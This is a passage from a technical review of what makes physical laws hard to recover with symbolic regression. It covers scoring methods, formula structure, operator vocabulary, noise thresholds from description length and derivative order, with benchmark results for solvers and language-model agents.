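Martinek's remedy is a list of acceptable forms for each law. During the search, a routine checks the current best formulas about every fifteen seconds. If one has a negligible error on test data, the routine simplifies it, rounds its constants to five digits and compares it with the list. It records near-perfect formulas that aren't on the list, and a person later decides whether to add them. An acceptable form may have at most 20% more operators and operands than the reference version.

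With this method, the rediscovery rate of SymbolicRegression.jl, the engine behind PySR, rose from the 26.7% reported by Matsubara and colleagues to 44.7%. It rose from 60% to 86% on the easy set, from 30% to 46% on the medium set and from 4% to 17.4% on the hard set. The hard set had the largest relative gain, as would be expected if longer formulas can be written in more ways that a checker could miss.

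But Martinek reran the searches instead of rescoring the old answers, and the new runs used a different time limit and set of operators. They also capped the length of candidate formulas at 50% above that of the true law, which gives the solver a hint that no scientist would have. Better scoring therefore accounts for some unknown part of the rise.

The order of the three sets stayed the same under all these changes. It also held for TiSR, a program that Matsubara and colleagues had not tested, which found 100% of the easy laws, 78% of the medium and 42.6% of the hard. The labels seem to give the same ranking with new solvers and settings, but the recovery rates for each label change.

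### Formulas of equal length

To find out what matters besides length, Sun and colleagues picked eight formulas of similar length but very different structure. They ran their full program, EGRL-SR, and several altered versions, again with twelve attempts per formula. EGRL-SR builds a formula one symbol at a time. The full version is designed to search across different kinds of structure, for instance by varying how deeply functions such as sine are nested, and it rewards a candidate only if it fits every data point. One altered version explores at random. Another keeps the structured exploration but rewards candidates for fitting closely, as most solvers do, and no longer learns from its failed attempts.

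| Formula | Full program | Random exploration | Reward for close fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*⁵ + *x*⁴ + *x*³ + *x*² + *x* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| sin(*x*²) + *x* + 1/3 | 100% | 75% | 8% |
| sin((*x* − 1)²) + *x*² | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| log(*x*⁵ + 2*x*³ + *x*) | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| sin(*x*²) cos *x* − 2 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| sin(*x*³) cos(*x*³) − 1 | 100% | 25% | 42% |
| sin(*x*² + 1) cos(*x*²) + *x* | 100% | 0% | 33% |
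| *x*^(1/5) | 83% | 0% | 8% |

With random exploration, recovery ranges from 0% to 100% among formulas of about the same length. The polynomial is easiest in every version. Formulas that apply a sine or logarithm to a long expression tend to be hard, probably because the solver gets little useful feedback until the whole inner expression is right.

The order of difficulty of the second and third formulas, however, reverses between two versions of the same program working on the same data. Random exploration found sin(*x*²) + *x* + 1/3 in nine of its twelve attempts and sin((*x* − 1)²) + *x*² in one. The version that rewards a close fit found the former once and the latter twelve times. A ranking by structure would therefore be wrong for at least one version. The full program found both formulas every time, so neither is hard in any absolute sense.

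### Laws that come apart

Structure can also make a long formula easy to recover. Many physical laws split into pieces that a solver can find separately, and Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark built AI Feynman around this in 2020. Their program first trains a neural network on the data to estimate the output at unmeasured points. It then looks for simplifying properties such as symmetry. If adding the same amount to *x*₁ and *x*₂ never changes the output, the law depends on them only through *x*₁ − *x*₂, so one column can replace two. Newton's law of gravitation has six coordinates when the positions of both bodies are written out, but only the three differences between them matter.

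Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, use the same idea and state the tests in terms of derivatives. If a law is a sum *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*), then its mixed second derivative, ∂²*f*/∂*x*∂*y*, is zero everywhere. If it is a product *g*(*x*)*h*(*y*), then

*f* · ∂²*f*/∂*x*∂*y* − (∂*f*/∂*x*)(∂*f*/∂*y*) = 0.

For example, if *f* = *x*²*y*, the first part is *x*²*y* · 2*x* and the second is 2*xy* · *x*², so they cancel. The solver can run these tests without knowing the formula.

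One of their worked examples is *y* = *μ*√(*B*₁² + *B*₂² + *B*₃²), the energy of a magnetic moment *μ* in a field with three components. Written with the four arithmetic operators and a square root, the formula needs six binary operators. With four variables as leaf symbols, there are about 8.9 billion trees of that size, not counting the ways to place the square root. The product test separates *μ* from the field. A further test shows that the output always rises fastest in the direction of the field, so it depends on the field components only through *B*₁² + *B*₂² + *B*₃². This leaves two functions of one variable, a plain multiple and a square root, and the program can find each by trying a short list of standard forms.

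Ibata and colleagues' program was the first to recover all 120 Feynman formulas exactly from noiseless data. Size alone did not prevent recovery of the longest formula, which has 40 nodes. Even with the shape of its expression tree fixed, there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in its operators and variables.

This success has two limits. The tests become unreliable when the second derivatives they use are off by about 10%, so noise can remove the advantage. The program also has a small library of templates for forms that recur in physics, such as the square of sin(*z*)/*z*. The Feynman formulas had been public for years, and a library chosen with physics in mind probably suits them better than laws from an unfamiliar field.

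How hard a law is to recover also depends on which shortcuts the solver has for breaking it into simpler parts. For the short formula sin(√2*x*₀ − *x*₁), the basic version of Ibata and colleagues' program tries only simple combinations of the two variables, and the best it finds is *x*₀ − *x*₁. With an added component that can find arbitrary coefficients, the program recovers √2 almost exactly.

### Size depends on the vocabulary

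The size of a law depends on the solver's *vocabulary*, the set of operators and ready-made functions from which it builds formulas. Suppose the law is (*x* + *y*)³. A solver with only the four arithmetic operators has to build the same bracket three times, as (*x* + *y*)(*x* + *y*)(*x* + *y*), which takes five operators and eleven nodes. With three leaf symbols, there are about 31 million trees of that size. If the solver also has a cube operator, the law needs only four nodes, and the same leaf symbols give 108 trees with one arithmetic operator and one cube operator.

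The new operator enlarges the search for every other law. With three leaf symbols, it raises the number of seven-node trees by about half, from 25,920 to 39,423. It is worth adding only if cubes are common in the laws to be found. Martinek supplied both a square and a cube operator in every run, so those results can't show how much the operators helped.

A very short law can be hard to recover if the solver lacks an operator it needs. *GSR* (Tohme, Liu and Youcef-Toumi, 2022) compares solvers on a standard set of small test formulas, with 100 runs each. Eureqa, the commercial version of Schmidt and Lipson's program, found *x*⁶ + *x*⁵ + *x*⁴ + *x*³ + *x*² + *x* in 70% of runs but never found √*x*, which is the simplest formula in the set as written. This is probably because the usual operators for this test set include exp and log but no square root, so a solver has to build √*x* as exp(½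 log *x*). DSR still found it in 96% of runs.

The fifth root in Sun and colleagues' table is a similar case. Their program has no root operator and no numerical constants, so it must construct the number 1/5, for example as *x*/(*x* + *x* + *x* + *x* + *x*). For the program, a formula a person would call trivial is therefore about as long as sin(*x*² + 1) cos(*x*²) + *x*.

The operations available to GSR, a program built by Tohme and colleagues, make some formulas easier to recover and others harder. Most solvers look for a formula *y* = *f*(*x*), but GSR can also transform the output, so it can express *y* = √(*x* + 5) as *y*² = *x* + 5. It found √*x* in all 100 runs. On a set of formulas designed to demonstrate this ability, switching it off made the average error about a hundred times larger. But GSR has no division operator, so it could only approximate three formulas containing quotients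 in another test set. A rival program recovered or came closer to recovering two of them.

A difficulty scale must therefore fix a vocabulary of operators before counting them. One list would probably be enough for ordinary symbolic regression programs, because most of them use arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms and a few trigonometric functions. This overlap may be why SRSD's three sets kept their order across so many programs. But operator counts based on that list would overrate the difficulty of a law that splits into simple pieces, at least for a solver that tests for such splits. Choosing a list is harder for language-model agents, since they can call any function available in Python and may have memorized whole formulas.

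## Noise and sample size

Most of the recovery rates so far came from noiseless data. On such data the true law fits exactly and a wrong formula usually leaves some error, so a solver can stop when it finds an exact fit. On noisy data even the true law leaves some error, so the solver needs a rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a longer formula. With enough noise, no rule will reliably pick out the true law.

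Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, worked out roughly how much noise that takes.

### The cost of a formula

They compare formulas by *description length*, the number of nats needed to state a formula and then the data with its help. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) For a formula *m* with *k* coefficients, fitted to *N* measurements, the description length is approximately

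*H*(*m*) = (*N*/2)·[ln(2π*s*²) + 1] + ((*k* + 1)/2)·ln *N* − ln *p*(*m*).

Here *s*² is the mean squared error of the fit, and the first term is the length needed to record the errors. The second is the length needed to state the *k* coefficients and the size of the noise, at ½ ln *N* each. The third is the length needed to state the formula's structure, where *p*(*m*) is the *prior*, the probability given to the structure before anyone looks at the data. An improbable structure takes longer to state. Adding terms to a formula usually reduces the first length and increases the other two. If the prior is right, the formula with the shortest description is also the most probable one.

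### Deriving the threshold

The simplest rival to any law is a constant, which amounts to the claim that the output depends on nothing. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ. The true law's errors are then pure noise, so *s*² = σ². The constant also misses all the variation that the law explains, so its *s*² is σ² + *V*, where *V* is the variance of the law's output over the conditions measured. The constant has one coefficient. Subtracting one description length from the other gives

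*H*(constant) − *H*(law) = (*N*/2)·ln(1 + *V*/σ²) − ((*k* − 1)/2)·ln *N* − Δ.

The last term, Δ = ln *p*(constant) − ln *p*(law), is the law's excess description length, the extra nats needed to state its structure instead of a constant. The first term is what the law saves by explaining the variation, and the other two are what it costs. While the difference is positive, the law is the shorter description. Setting it to zero and solving for σ gives the threshold:

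σ× = √( *V* / (exp[(2Δ + (*k* − 1)·ln *N*)/*N*] − 1) ).

With many measurements this simplifies to

σ× ≈ √( *VN* / (2Δ + (*k* − 1)·ln *N*) ).

The threshold therefore grows roughly as the square root of *N*, so four times as many measurements make up for about twice the noise. Enough measurements can overcome any finite amount of random noise, but not the error of a miscalibrated instrument, which doesn't average out.

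For a law with *V* = 1, three coefficients and an excess description length of 10 nats, the prior makes a constant e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the law. With 100 measurements, the exponent is (20 + 2 × 4.605)/100 = 0.292. Its exponential is 1.339, so the threshold is √(1/0.339) = 1.72. The noise can therefore be up to 1.72 times as large as the law's own variation before a constant becomes the better description. The table gives the threshold for other cases with *V* = 1 and three coefficients.

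| Measurements | Excess of 10 nats | Excess of 40 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.39 | 3.19 |

These thresholds are surprisingly high. At a noise level of 1.72, the true law explains only 25% of the variance in the measurements, and at 5.39 only 3%. Complexity lowers the threshold most when data are scarce. Raising it from 10 to 40 nats divides the threshold by four with 25 measurements, but by less than two with 1,000. The simplified formula is unreliable for small datasets. For the 40-nat law with 100 measurements, it gives a threshold of 1.06 instead of 0.83.

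### Why the threshold is only an upper bound

Above the threshold, a constant is a shorter description than the true law, so the true law is certainly not the shortest. Below it, some other formula may still be shorter than the true law, because a constant is only one of many alternatives.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues looked for such rivals with a program that samples formulas in proportion to their probability given the data. For one law in two variables, they generated 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. Once the noise passed about 0.6, the program began to find formulas more probable than the true law on some datasets. Above 2, it found them on nearly all datasets. Constants and similarly trivial formulas hardly appeared below 2, so the first formulas to overtake the true law must have been more elaborate. According to *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025), a review of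 this line of work, several quite different formulas account for the same data about equally well near the threshold.

Even so, the bound was close to the noise level at which recovery dropped sharply. When the researchers divided each noise level by the law's threshold, the recovery curves for two laws and five sample sizes, from 25 to 400 points, fell onto a single curve. This is the best evidence that the ratio σ/σ× could measure difficulty, though two laws are limited support for a general rule.

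The threshold also depends on the prior, which in this case comes from a collection of published equations and reproduces how often each operator occurs in them. Each use of an operator adds to Δ, and rare operators add more, so Δ is a kind of weighted formula size. A different collection would give different weights and a different threshold.

The claim that "no method" can find the law above the threshold applies to average performance. The proof shows that if laws are drawn from the prior, no method does better overall than choosing the most probable formula. A solver biased towards one particular law can still find it in very noisy data. For example, a program that always answers 36/*d*² recovers that law at any noise level but fails on every other law. A physicist who already suspects an inverse-square law has, in effect, a smaller Δ and a higher threshold.

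More data improves prediction much more smoothly than it improves identification. *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) studies the gap between a formula's error on its training data and on new data. For expression trees of depth four, the median gap shrank steadily from 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ with 50 samples to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ with 5,000. The theory behind these tests assumes a fixed set of candidate formulas and does not cover the search for the right one.

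### What "10% noise" has meant

Benchmarks state noise as a percentage, but not always of the same quantity. In SRBench, the 2021 benchmark by La Cava and colleagues, the standard levels are 0, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the target's root mean square, and each level sets the standard deviation of the noise. At the 10% level, the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the target's if the target has a mean of zero, but about 17 times the target's if the target is spread evenly between 100 and 102.

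Its successor, a competition described by de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues in *SRBench++*, defines the noise level as the noise's share of the total variance. At a level of 10%, the noise's standard deviation is one third of the signal's. For a target centred on zero, that is over three times as much noise as the older convention gives. The noise test used one formula, (0.11*x*⁴ − 1.4*x*³)/(0.68*x*² + 1), at levels of 5%, 10% and 15%. Solvers trained on noisy data, and the organisers scored them on clean data. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* reports that noise lowered R² by up to 20% in the competition, while almost every solver kept its formulas short. The noise test scored accuracy and simplicity, so it doesn't show whether any solver kept the right structure.

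### How much noise solvers tolerate

Otte and colleagues used the older protocol on 14 problems from the Strogatz collection. Each problem has two variables and 400 rows, 300 of them for training. The target is a rate of change, and the noise is added directly to it, so solvers don't have to differentiate noisy measurements, which would amplify the noise. The pass mark was again an R² above 0.999.

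| Solver | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| RASR | 99.3% | 65.0% |
| Operon | 86.4% | 5.0% |

At 10% noise, two other programs, Flash-ANSR and GP-GOMEA, passed 41.4% and 32.1% of runs, and two more passed none. Even the true law would reach an R² of only about 0.99 if the test data had that much noise, so the pass mark makes sense only if the test data are noise-free.

RASR had an advantage in this test because 60% of its synthetic training datasets contained added noise, while earlier pre-trained solvers learned mostly from clean data.

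RASR lost much less on the Feynman problems than on the Strogatz problems, falling from 78.9% to 72.5%, while AI Feynman fell from 73.2% to 9.9% on the Feynman problems. The Feynman problems have 100,000 rows, of which RASR used up to 2,048. More data may explain RASR's smaller drop, but the laws are different too.

Language-model agents seem sensitive to far smaller errors. Zheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise at levels of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 to the experiments that GPT-5-mini ran in NewtonBench. Even the lowest level cut its accuracy by 13–15%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the model's average accuracy without noise or a code tool varied by only about 0.2 percentage points between repeated runs. Accuracy fell just as fast when the model could run code, which suggests that arithmetic errors didn't cause the drop.

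In a third test, Xia, Sun and Liu (2025) added noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 to the training data for 129 problems. They compared other methods with their own system, *SR-Scientist*, in which a language model writes code to analyse a table of data and test formulas against it. Every method got worse as the noise increased. SR-Scientist stayed ahead of the others, but the researchers still call its drop in performance significant.

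This mainly tests prediction, though, because SR-Scientist found too few true laws from clean data for noise to reduce that number much. A formula counted as accurate if its predictions were within 1% of the true values, ignoring the worst 5% of them. SR-Scientist, with GPT-OSS-120B as its language model, met that standard on 63.6% of problems from clean data but found the true law on only 7%.

### Limits of the data and weaknesses of the solver

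By the threshold formula, noise of 10% of the signal's standard deviation should be no obstacle on the Strogatz problems. With 300 training rows and three coefficients, a law with an excess of 40 nats has a threshold of about 1.7, roughly 17 times that noise level. The excess would have to be nearly 700 nats to lower the threshold to 0.1. More elaborate rivals could displace the law at lower noise than a constant does, but a 17-fold margin leaves a lot of room for this.

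A solver that finds the right structure can meet the pass mark despite the noise. When it fits *k* coefficients by least squares, noise adds an average squared error of about *k*σ²/*N* to its predictions. With three coefficients, that is 3 × 0.01/300 = 0.0001 of the signal's variance, a tenth of what the pass mark allows. With thirty, it would be 0.001, the most the pass mark allows. Operon probably fails because its formulas have too many coefficients. On the Feynman problems, they grew from 70 to 89 nodes as the noise rose, while RASR's stayed at 34.

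RASR passed 65% of runs on the same problems as Operon, so the data were good enough in at least that many cases, and at least 60 percentage points of Operon's failures were due to the solver rather than the data. *LLM-ACES* (2026), which uses a language model to guide the search for equations of motion, also reports large differences between solvers given the same noisy data. But comparing solvers can't explain RASR's own loss of 34 points, because it is unknown whether a better solver exists.

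The loss in NewtonBench also looks like a weakness of the solver. If the noise is 0.0001 of the signal's standard deviation, then by the formula ten measurements are enough for a three-coefficient law with an excess of up to about 90 nats, though the approximation is rough for so few points. Perhaps the agent relies on exact matches. In clean data, doubling the distance divides an inverse-square force by exactly 4, and a correct formula reproduces every digit. With slight noise, the ratio might be 3.9996, and the agent has to judge whether a small mismatch is measurement error or a missing term. This explanation is untested, and it fails if the noise is a fixed amount added to tiny forces.

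SR-Scientist's sensitivity to noise comes partly from how it selects a formula. It submits whichever formula fits the observed data best, and limits complexity only by capping the number of coefficients at ten. When the data are noisy, this rule favours formulas that fit the noise, even when the search has already found the true law.

Fitting the true law's coefficients to the same noisy data the solver had, then comparing the law's description length with that of the solver's answer, would settle each case. If the true law is shorter, the data favoured it and the solver is at fault. If it is longer, the data could not have singled out the law under that prior, and more searching would not have helped. For an agent, the test should use the measurements it actually collected. A second comparison, using a well-designed set of experiments of the same size, would show whether the agent failed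 because it measured too little.

Exhaustive search offers another check for short formulas. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, notes that ordinary programs have an unknown chance of missing any given good formula. His method tries every formula up to a certain size and ranks them by description length. If the true law is within that size but doesn't rank first, the search can't have caused the failure. Running the method at several noise levels would show the actual noise limit for identifying small laws, including the effect of every competing formula up to that size.

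### What remains recoverable in noisy data

Data too noisy to reveal an exact law can still show which variables belong in it. Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026), in *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, simulated two quantities, *x* and *y*, where *x* influences *y* but not the reverse. They recorded 2,000 time steps and counted how often each variable appeared in the formulas that their program sampled. At noise levels of 4 and 10, both above the threshold, the exact law could not be recovered, but the program still identified which variables mattered. At the highest noise level, the least frequent correct link appeared in 74% of the sampled formulas.

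*LLM-AutoSciLab* reports a similar pattern in a task about networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Moderate noise sharply reduced how often the system got the entire network right, but its accuracy on individual links declined slowly. Noise tolerance therefore depends on whether the task requires the full structure or just the relevant variables.

Noise can even help. In the simulation by Guimerà and colleagues, the program recovered the exact law for *x* at a noise level of 0.4 but only an approximation at 0.04. The noise in this system disturbs *x* itself rather than its measurement, and the disturbance carries over into the next step. With little noise, *x* stayed within a narrow range where other formulas closely matched the true one. Larger disturbances pushed *x* into regions where the formulas differed. In the threshold formula, this kind of noise raises both *V* and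 σ.

An agent that runs its own experiments can raise *V* deliberately. In an example from Wiemann and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 was studying a simulated world with 50% noise when it noticed that two identical experiments had given very different positions. It considered heavy noise and chaotic motion as explanations. It estimated the noise at about 3 units of distance, then calculated that a plausible force would move its test particle by only 0.0125 units in the first half unit of time. Waiting ten times as long would increase that displacement about a hundredfold, and averaging repeated runs would reduce the noise.

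### What a difficulty scale should record

A scale should state the noise as a fraction of the law's threshold, σ/σ×, where σ× is the noise level at which the true law stops being the best description. It should also state the prior used to calculate the threshold. Suppose two tasks both have noise at 10% of the signal's standard deviation. The first has 1,000 measurements and a three-coefficient law with an excess of 10 nats, so its ratio is 0.1/5.39, or about 0.02. The second has 25 measurements and an excess of 40 nats, so its ratio is 0.1/0.18, or about 0.55. The second task is much closer to its threshold, although the noise percentage is the same for both.

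When the solver chooses its own experiments, *N* and *V* aren't fixed in advance. The scale can set *N* to the largest number of measurements the task allows and *V* to the variance over a sensible range of settings, which gives the ratio a competent experimenter would get.

The ratio measures only what can be discovered from the data. GPT-5-mini lost accuracy at a noise level that should have been far below the threshold for most laws, so going from exact to slightly noisy data may matter more for agents than the ratio does. A scale for agents should therefore record separately whether the data contain any noise.

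## Order of derivatives

Many laws describe how fast something changes. For a weight on a spring, in convenient units, the acceleration is *x*″ = −*x*, where *x* is the position. The Strogatz problems in the last section gave solvers the rates of change directly, but most experiments record only positions and times. The solver must then use the positions to compute the rates of change it tries to match, and these computed values are far noisier than the measurements.

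The *order* of a law is that of its highest derivative. Velocity is a first derivative and acceleration a second, so the spring law has order two. Such a law is hard to discover both because of the noise and because position alone doesn't determine velocity. The weight passes the same point on the way up and on the way down, so no formula of the form *x*′ = *f*(*x*) fits its motion. The law is equivalent to a pair of first-order laws, *x*′ = *v* and *v*′ = −*x*, but *v* isn't in the data.

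### How differencing amplifies noise

Suppose the solver has readings *y* = *x* + ε at intervals of *h*, where the errors ε are independent and have standard deviation σ. The usual estimate of the velocity is the central difference

*x*′(*t*) ≈ [*y*(*t* + *h*) − *y*(*t* − *h*)] / (2*h*).

The two errors add a variance of 2σ²/(4*h*²), so the noise in the velocity is σ/(√2·*h*). The corresponding estimate of the acceleration is

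*x*″(*t*) ≈ [*y*(*t* + *h*) − 2*y*(*t*) + *y*(*t* − *h*)] / *h*².

Here the errors have weights of 1, −2 and 1, whose squares add up to 6, so the noise is √6·σ/*h*².

With σ = 0.001 and *h* = 0.01, these come to about 0.07 and 24.5. If the weight moves as *x* = sin *t*, its position, velocity and acceleration all have an amplitude of 1. An error of 0.1% in position therefore becomes 7% in velocity and about 2,450% in acceleration. The error in acceleration is far above the noise threshold for a law this simple, even with a thousand readings. The same calculation gives errors of about 1,600 in the third derivative and 840,000 in the fourth.

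A longer step reduces the noise but makes the difference a worse approximation to the derivative. The resulting *truncation error* is about *h*²*x*‴/6 for the velocity and *h*²*x*⁗/12 for the acceleration. The table gives the noise error and the largest truncation error for *x* = sin *t* and σ = 0.001.

| Step *h* | Velocity: noise | Velocity: truncation | Acceleration: noise | Acceleration: truncation |
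|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.00002 | 24.5 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 0.0017 | 0.24 | 0.0008 |
| 0.4 | 0.0018 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.16 | 0.0024 | 0.08 |

The step that minimises the sum of the squared errors is (3σ)^(1/3), or 0.14, for the velocity and (864σ²)^(1/8), or 0.41, for the acceleration. At these steps, the total error is about 0.006 for the velocity and 0.020 for the acceleration. The acceleration error is then only about three times the velocity error, compared with about 350 times at *h* = 0.01.

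Frequent recording does no harm, since the solver can take differences between readings that are further apart. But choosing how far apart is difficult, because the best step depends on the higher derivatives of the motion, which the solver doesn't know in advance. A weight that oscillates ten times as fast, for example, needs a much shorter step.

### Ways to avoid noisy derivatives

Smoothing means fitting a simple curve to a stretch of readings and differentiating the curve. In the example with *h* = 0.01, fitting a parabola to 21 successive readings cuts the noise from 0.07 to 0.0036 in the velocity and from 24.5 to 0.13 in the acceleration. This works only if the true motion is close to a parabola over that stretch.

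In *Discovering physical laws with parallel combinatorial tree search*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2024) used smoothed derivatives to test solvers on 16 chaotic systems with 1% noise in the recorded paths. With about ten minutes per run, their own program recovered the equations more often than the other solvers, including PySR. They also used data from a real motor-driven positioning device, whose friction force flips sign when the motion reverses, a sudden jump that smoothing blurs. Their program still found the right equation, but they had specified that the acceleration depends on position, velocity and motor force, so it didn't have to discover the law's order.

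Another approach is to integrate the law instead of differentiating the data. If *x*′ = *f*(*x*), then *x*(*t*) − *x*(0) equals the integral of *f*(*x*) from 0 to *t*. The integral form of SINDy fits the change in position as a weighted sum of the integrals of its library terms. The noise in *x*(*t*) − *x*(0) is then √2·σ, or 0.0014 in the example, instead of 0.07.

The *weak form* extends this to higher orders. The solver multiplies both sides of the law by a smooth function φ(*t*) that is zero, with zero slope, at both ends of a time window. Integrating by parts twice turns *x*″ = *f*(*x*) into

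∫ φ″ *x* d*t* = ∫ φ *f*(*x*) d*t*.

Both derivatives now apply to φ, which is known exactly. With φ = (1 − *t*²)² on a window from −1 to 1 and a reading every 0.01, the noise on the left-hand side is about 0.0005. The weak form is this accurate because the errors in neighbouring accelerations are related. An error in one reading enters three successive accelerations with weights of 1, −2 and 1, so its contributions nearly cancel in a weighted average. A solver that treats the noise of 24.5 as independent from row to row does not use this relation.

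The weak form can't remove every derivative. A friction term −*cx*′ becomes *c*∫φ′*x* d*t*, which doesn't contain the velocity, but drag proportional to the square of the velocity still requires it. Noise also biases nonlinear terms. For example, the average of *y*² is *x*² + σ², not *x*².

Solvers can avoid derivatives by simulating each candidate law and comparing the simulated path with the recorded one. An unmeasured starting velocity then becomes one more number to fit. However, every candidate needs many simulations, and the search for its coefficients can get stuck on poor values. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) fitted the true structures of 40 systems, 24 of them dynamical, in this way. The fitted laws predicted new conditions accurately for 24 of the 40 systems when the fit started from random coefficients, and for all 40 when it started from the true ones. In 13 of the 16 failures,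 the true coefficients fitted the data better than the ones the fit had found. A solver could therefore reject the right structure because it had fitted its coefficients badly.

### Transformers trained on differential equations

A neural network can also learn to infer equations directly from a recorded path. For *ODEFormer*, d'Ascoli, Becker and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on about 50 million random systems of first-order equations with simulated paths. They added up to 10% noise to these paths and deleted up to half the points. ODEFormer takes seconds to propose equations for a new path and doesn't compute any derivatives, but it relies on the new law resembling the random ones from its training.

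To test ODEFormer, d'Ascoli and colleagues assembled ODEBench, a set of 63 known systems, of which 23 have one variable, 28 have two, 10 have three and 2 have four. A proposed system passed if its simulated path had an R² above 0.9. ODEFormer had the best average over all levels of noise and missing data, although PySR sometimes beat it on very clean data. When they started the same systems from a new point, every solver's pass rate fell by about half, so many equations that fitted the recorded path were probably wrong.

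In a separate test on random systems, accuracy also fell as the number of variables rose. With one variable, ODEFormer reproduced the recorded path in 85% of cases and a path from a new starting point in 60%.

Later papers that use ODEBench to compare solvers include *DDOT* (2025), which introduces another transformer. *Al-Khwarizmi* (2025) reports finding 60% more models with an R² above 0.99 than ODEFormer did on two benchmarks. However, its language models also receive plots and descriptions of the system, so some of that gain may come from prior knowledge.

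*MDBench* (Ziaei Bideh, Georgievska and Gryak, 2025) tested ODEFormer and other solvers on ODEBench with noise from 1% to 32%. ODEFormer predicted rates of change well up to about 3% noise but got rapidly worse from 10% noise, the highest level in its training data.

None of these ODEBench results measures the effect of order. Ten of the 28 two-variable systems are second-order laws, such as those of the pendulum and the spring, but the benchmark provides the velocity as the second variable, which makes each a fully observed first-order problem. D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that ODEFormer could handle a second-order law from positions alone only if someone first estimated the velocities, which brings the usual problems of differencing noisy data. They suggest hiding some variables during training as a possible remedy.

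### Derivatives in space

A *partial differential equation* describes a quantity that varies over both space and time. Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, is ∂*u*/∂*t* = −*u* ∂*u*/∂*x* + ν ∂²*u*/∂*x*², where *u* is the velocity of the fluid and ν its viscosity. A solver usually needs derivatives in both time and space to find such a law.

PDE-FIND, which Samuel Rudy and colleagues published in 2017, extends SINDy to these laws. It computes the spatial derivatives of the data, adds them and their products with *u* to the library, and selects a few terms as before. Weak SINDy, which Daniel Messenger and David Bortz published in 2021, instead multiplies the equation by a smooth function of space and time and integrates by parts, which moves the derivatives from the data to the smooth function. This works for *u* ∂*u*/∂*x*, because it is half the derivative of *u*², but not for (∂*u*/∂*x*)².

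The tests by Ziaei Bideh and colleagues include 14 systems of partial differential equations. A solver identified a system if it found every term, with all coefficients within 5% of their true values. On noiseless data, weak SINDy and PySR each identified the same six systems:

| System | Highest spatial derivative |
|---|---|
| Advection | First |
| Burgers | Second |
| Advection and diffusion in two dimensions | Second |
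| Solar heating of the ground, in one dimension | Second |
| Korteweg–de Vries (shallow-water waves) | Third |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (fluid films) | Fourth |

No solver identified any of the other eight systems, and none of these has a spatial derivative above second order. They have more variables, more spatial dimensions or a heat source that varies from place to place. All but two also have more than one of these features or a much larger library of candidate terms than the six systems in the table. The two exceptions, solar heating in two dimensions and the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, each have only one of these features and a set of candidate variables and derivatives about as large as the one for advection and diffusion.

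Some solvers failed on high-order equations even without noise. Operon identified the advection and Burgers equations but missed the third- and fourth-order ones. PDE-FIND, weak SINDy and PySR all found both of those, so the clean data were sufficient and the failures were due to Operon.

Noise makes high derivatives harder to estimate. On the grid for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where points are about 0.1 apart, 1% noise in a value of 1 becomes noise of about 900 in the fourth derivative. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues divided each solver's error at 1% noise by its error on clean data. The logarithm of this ratio averaged 3.13 for partial differential equations and 0.88 for ordinary ones, which have derivatives only in time. If these are natural logarithms, the error grew about 23-fold and 2.4-fold. They attribute the gap partly to higher derivatives. However, results varied widely within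 both groups, and the ratio is also large whenever the clean error is close to zero.

Weak SINDy had significantly lower errors than PySR and Operon on clean data and on data with up to about 3% noise, as expected if differentiation causes much of the error.

### Does order predict difficulty for agents?

Ji and colleagues tested nine language models as agents on simulated systems with unfamiliar laws. An agent solved a system if the law it proposed made predictions under new conditions with an error below a tenth of the system's variation. GPT 6 Astra solved all 12 systems with spatial derivatives but only 18 of the other 36 deterministic dynamical systems.

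| Kind of system | Systems | GPT 6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction and diffusion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 94% |
| Transport | 4 | 4 | 4 | 86% |
| Waves | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| Delayed feedback | 4 | 4 | 4 | 86% |
| Networks of 5 to 32 nodes | 12 | 8 | 3 | 11% |
| Other systems without spatial derivatives | 20 | 6 | 3 | 11% |

If spatial derivatives made laws hard for agents to discover, the top three rows would have the lowest scores. But the systems in those rows also differ from the rest in several other ways.

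The published counts imply that at most 3 of the 12 spatial systems had a hidden variable, compared with 18 of the 20 systems in the bottom row. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because agents still failed on most of those 18 systems when the researchers recorded every hidden variable.

The spatial laws also follow narrower templates. For example, a transport law combines flow, diffusion, losses and forcing, whereas many laws in the bottom row are sums of randomly chosen products. No spatial law had a derivative above second order, and the agents' modelling language had built-in operators for the derivatives they needed.

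The tests were probably also more forgiving for the spatial systems, where the longest test runs lasted four times as long as a standard run, compared with ten times for most of the other systems. In ten of the 88 successes on spatial systems, the agent submitted a linear textbook law, although none of the true laws was a textbook model.

Finally, the agents never had to differentiate noisy data, because the benchmark's fitting program simulates each proposed law and compares the result with the measurements. PDE-FIND did have to compute spatial derivatives, from at most 32 sensors, and solved only 1 of the 12 systems. It also had a fixed library and couldn't choose its experiments, so the derivatives account for only part of the gap between it and the agents. On the one spatial system where it finished a run with noiseless data, it passed the tests under new conditions but failed the long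 run.

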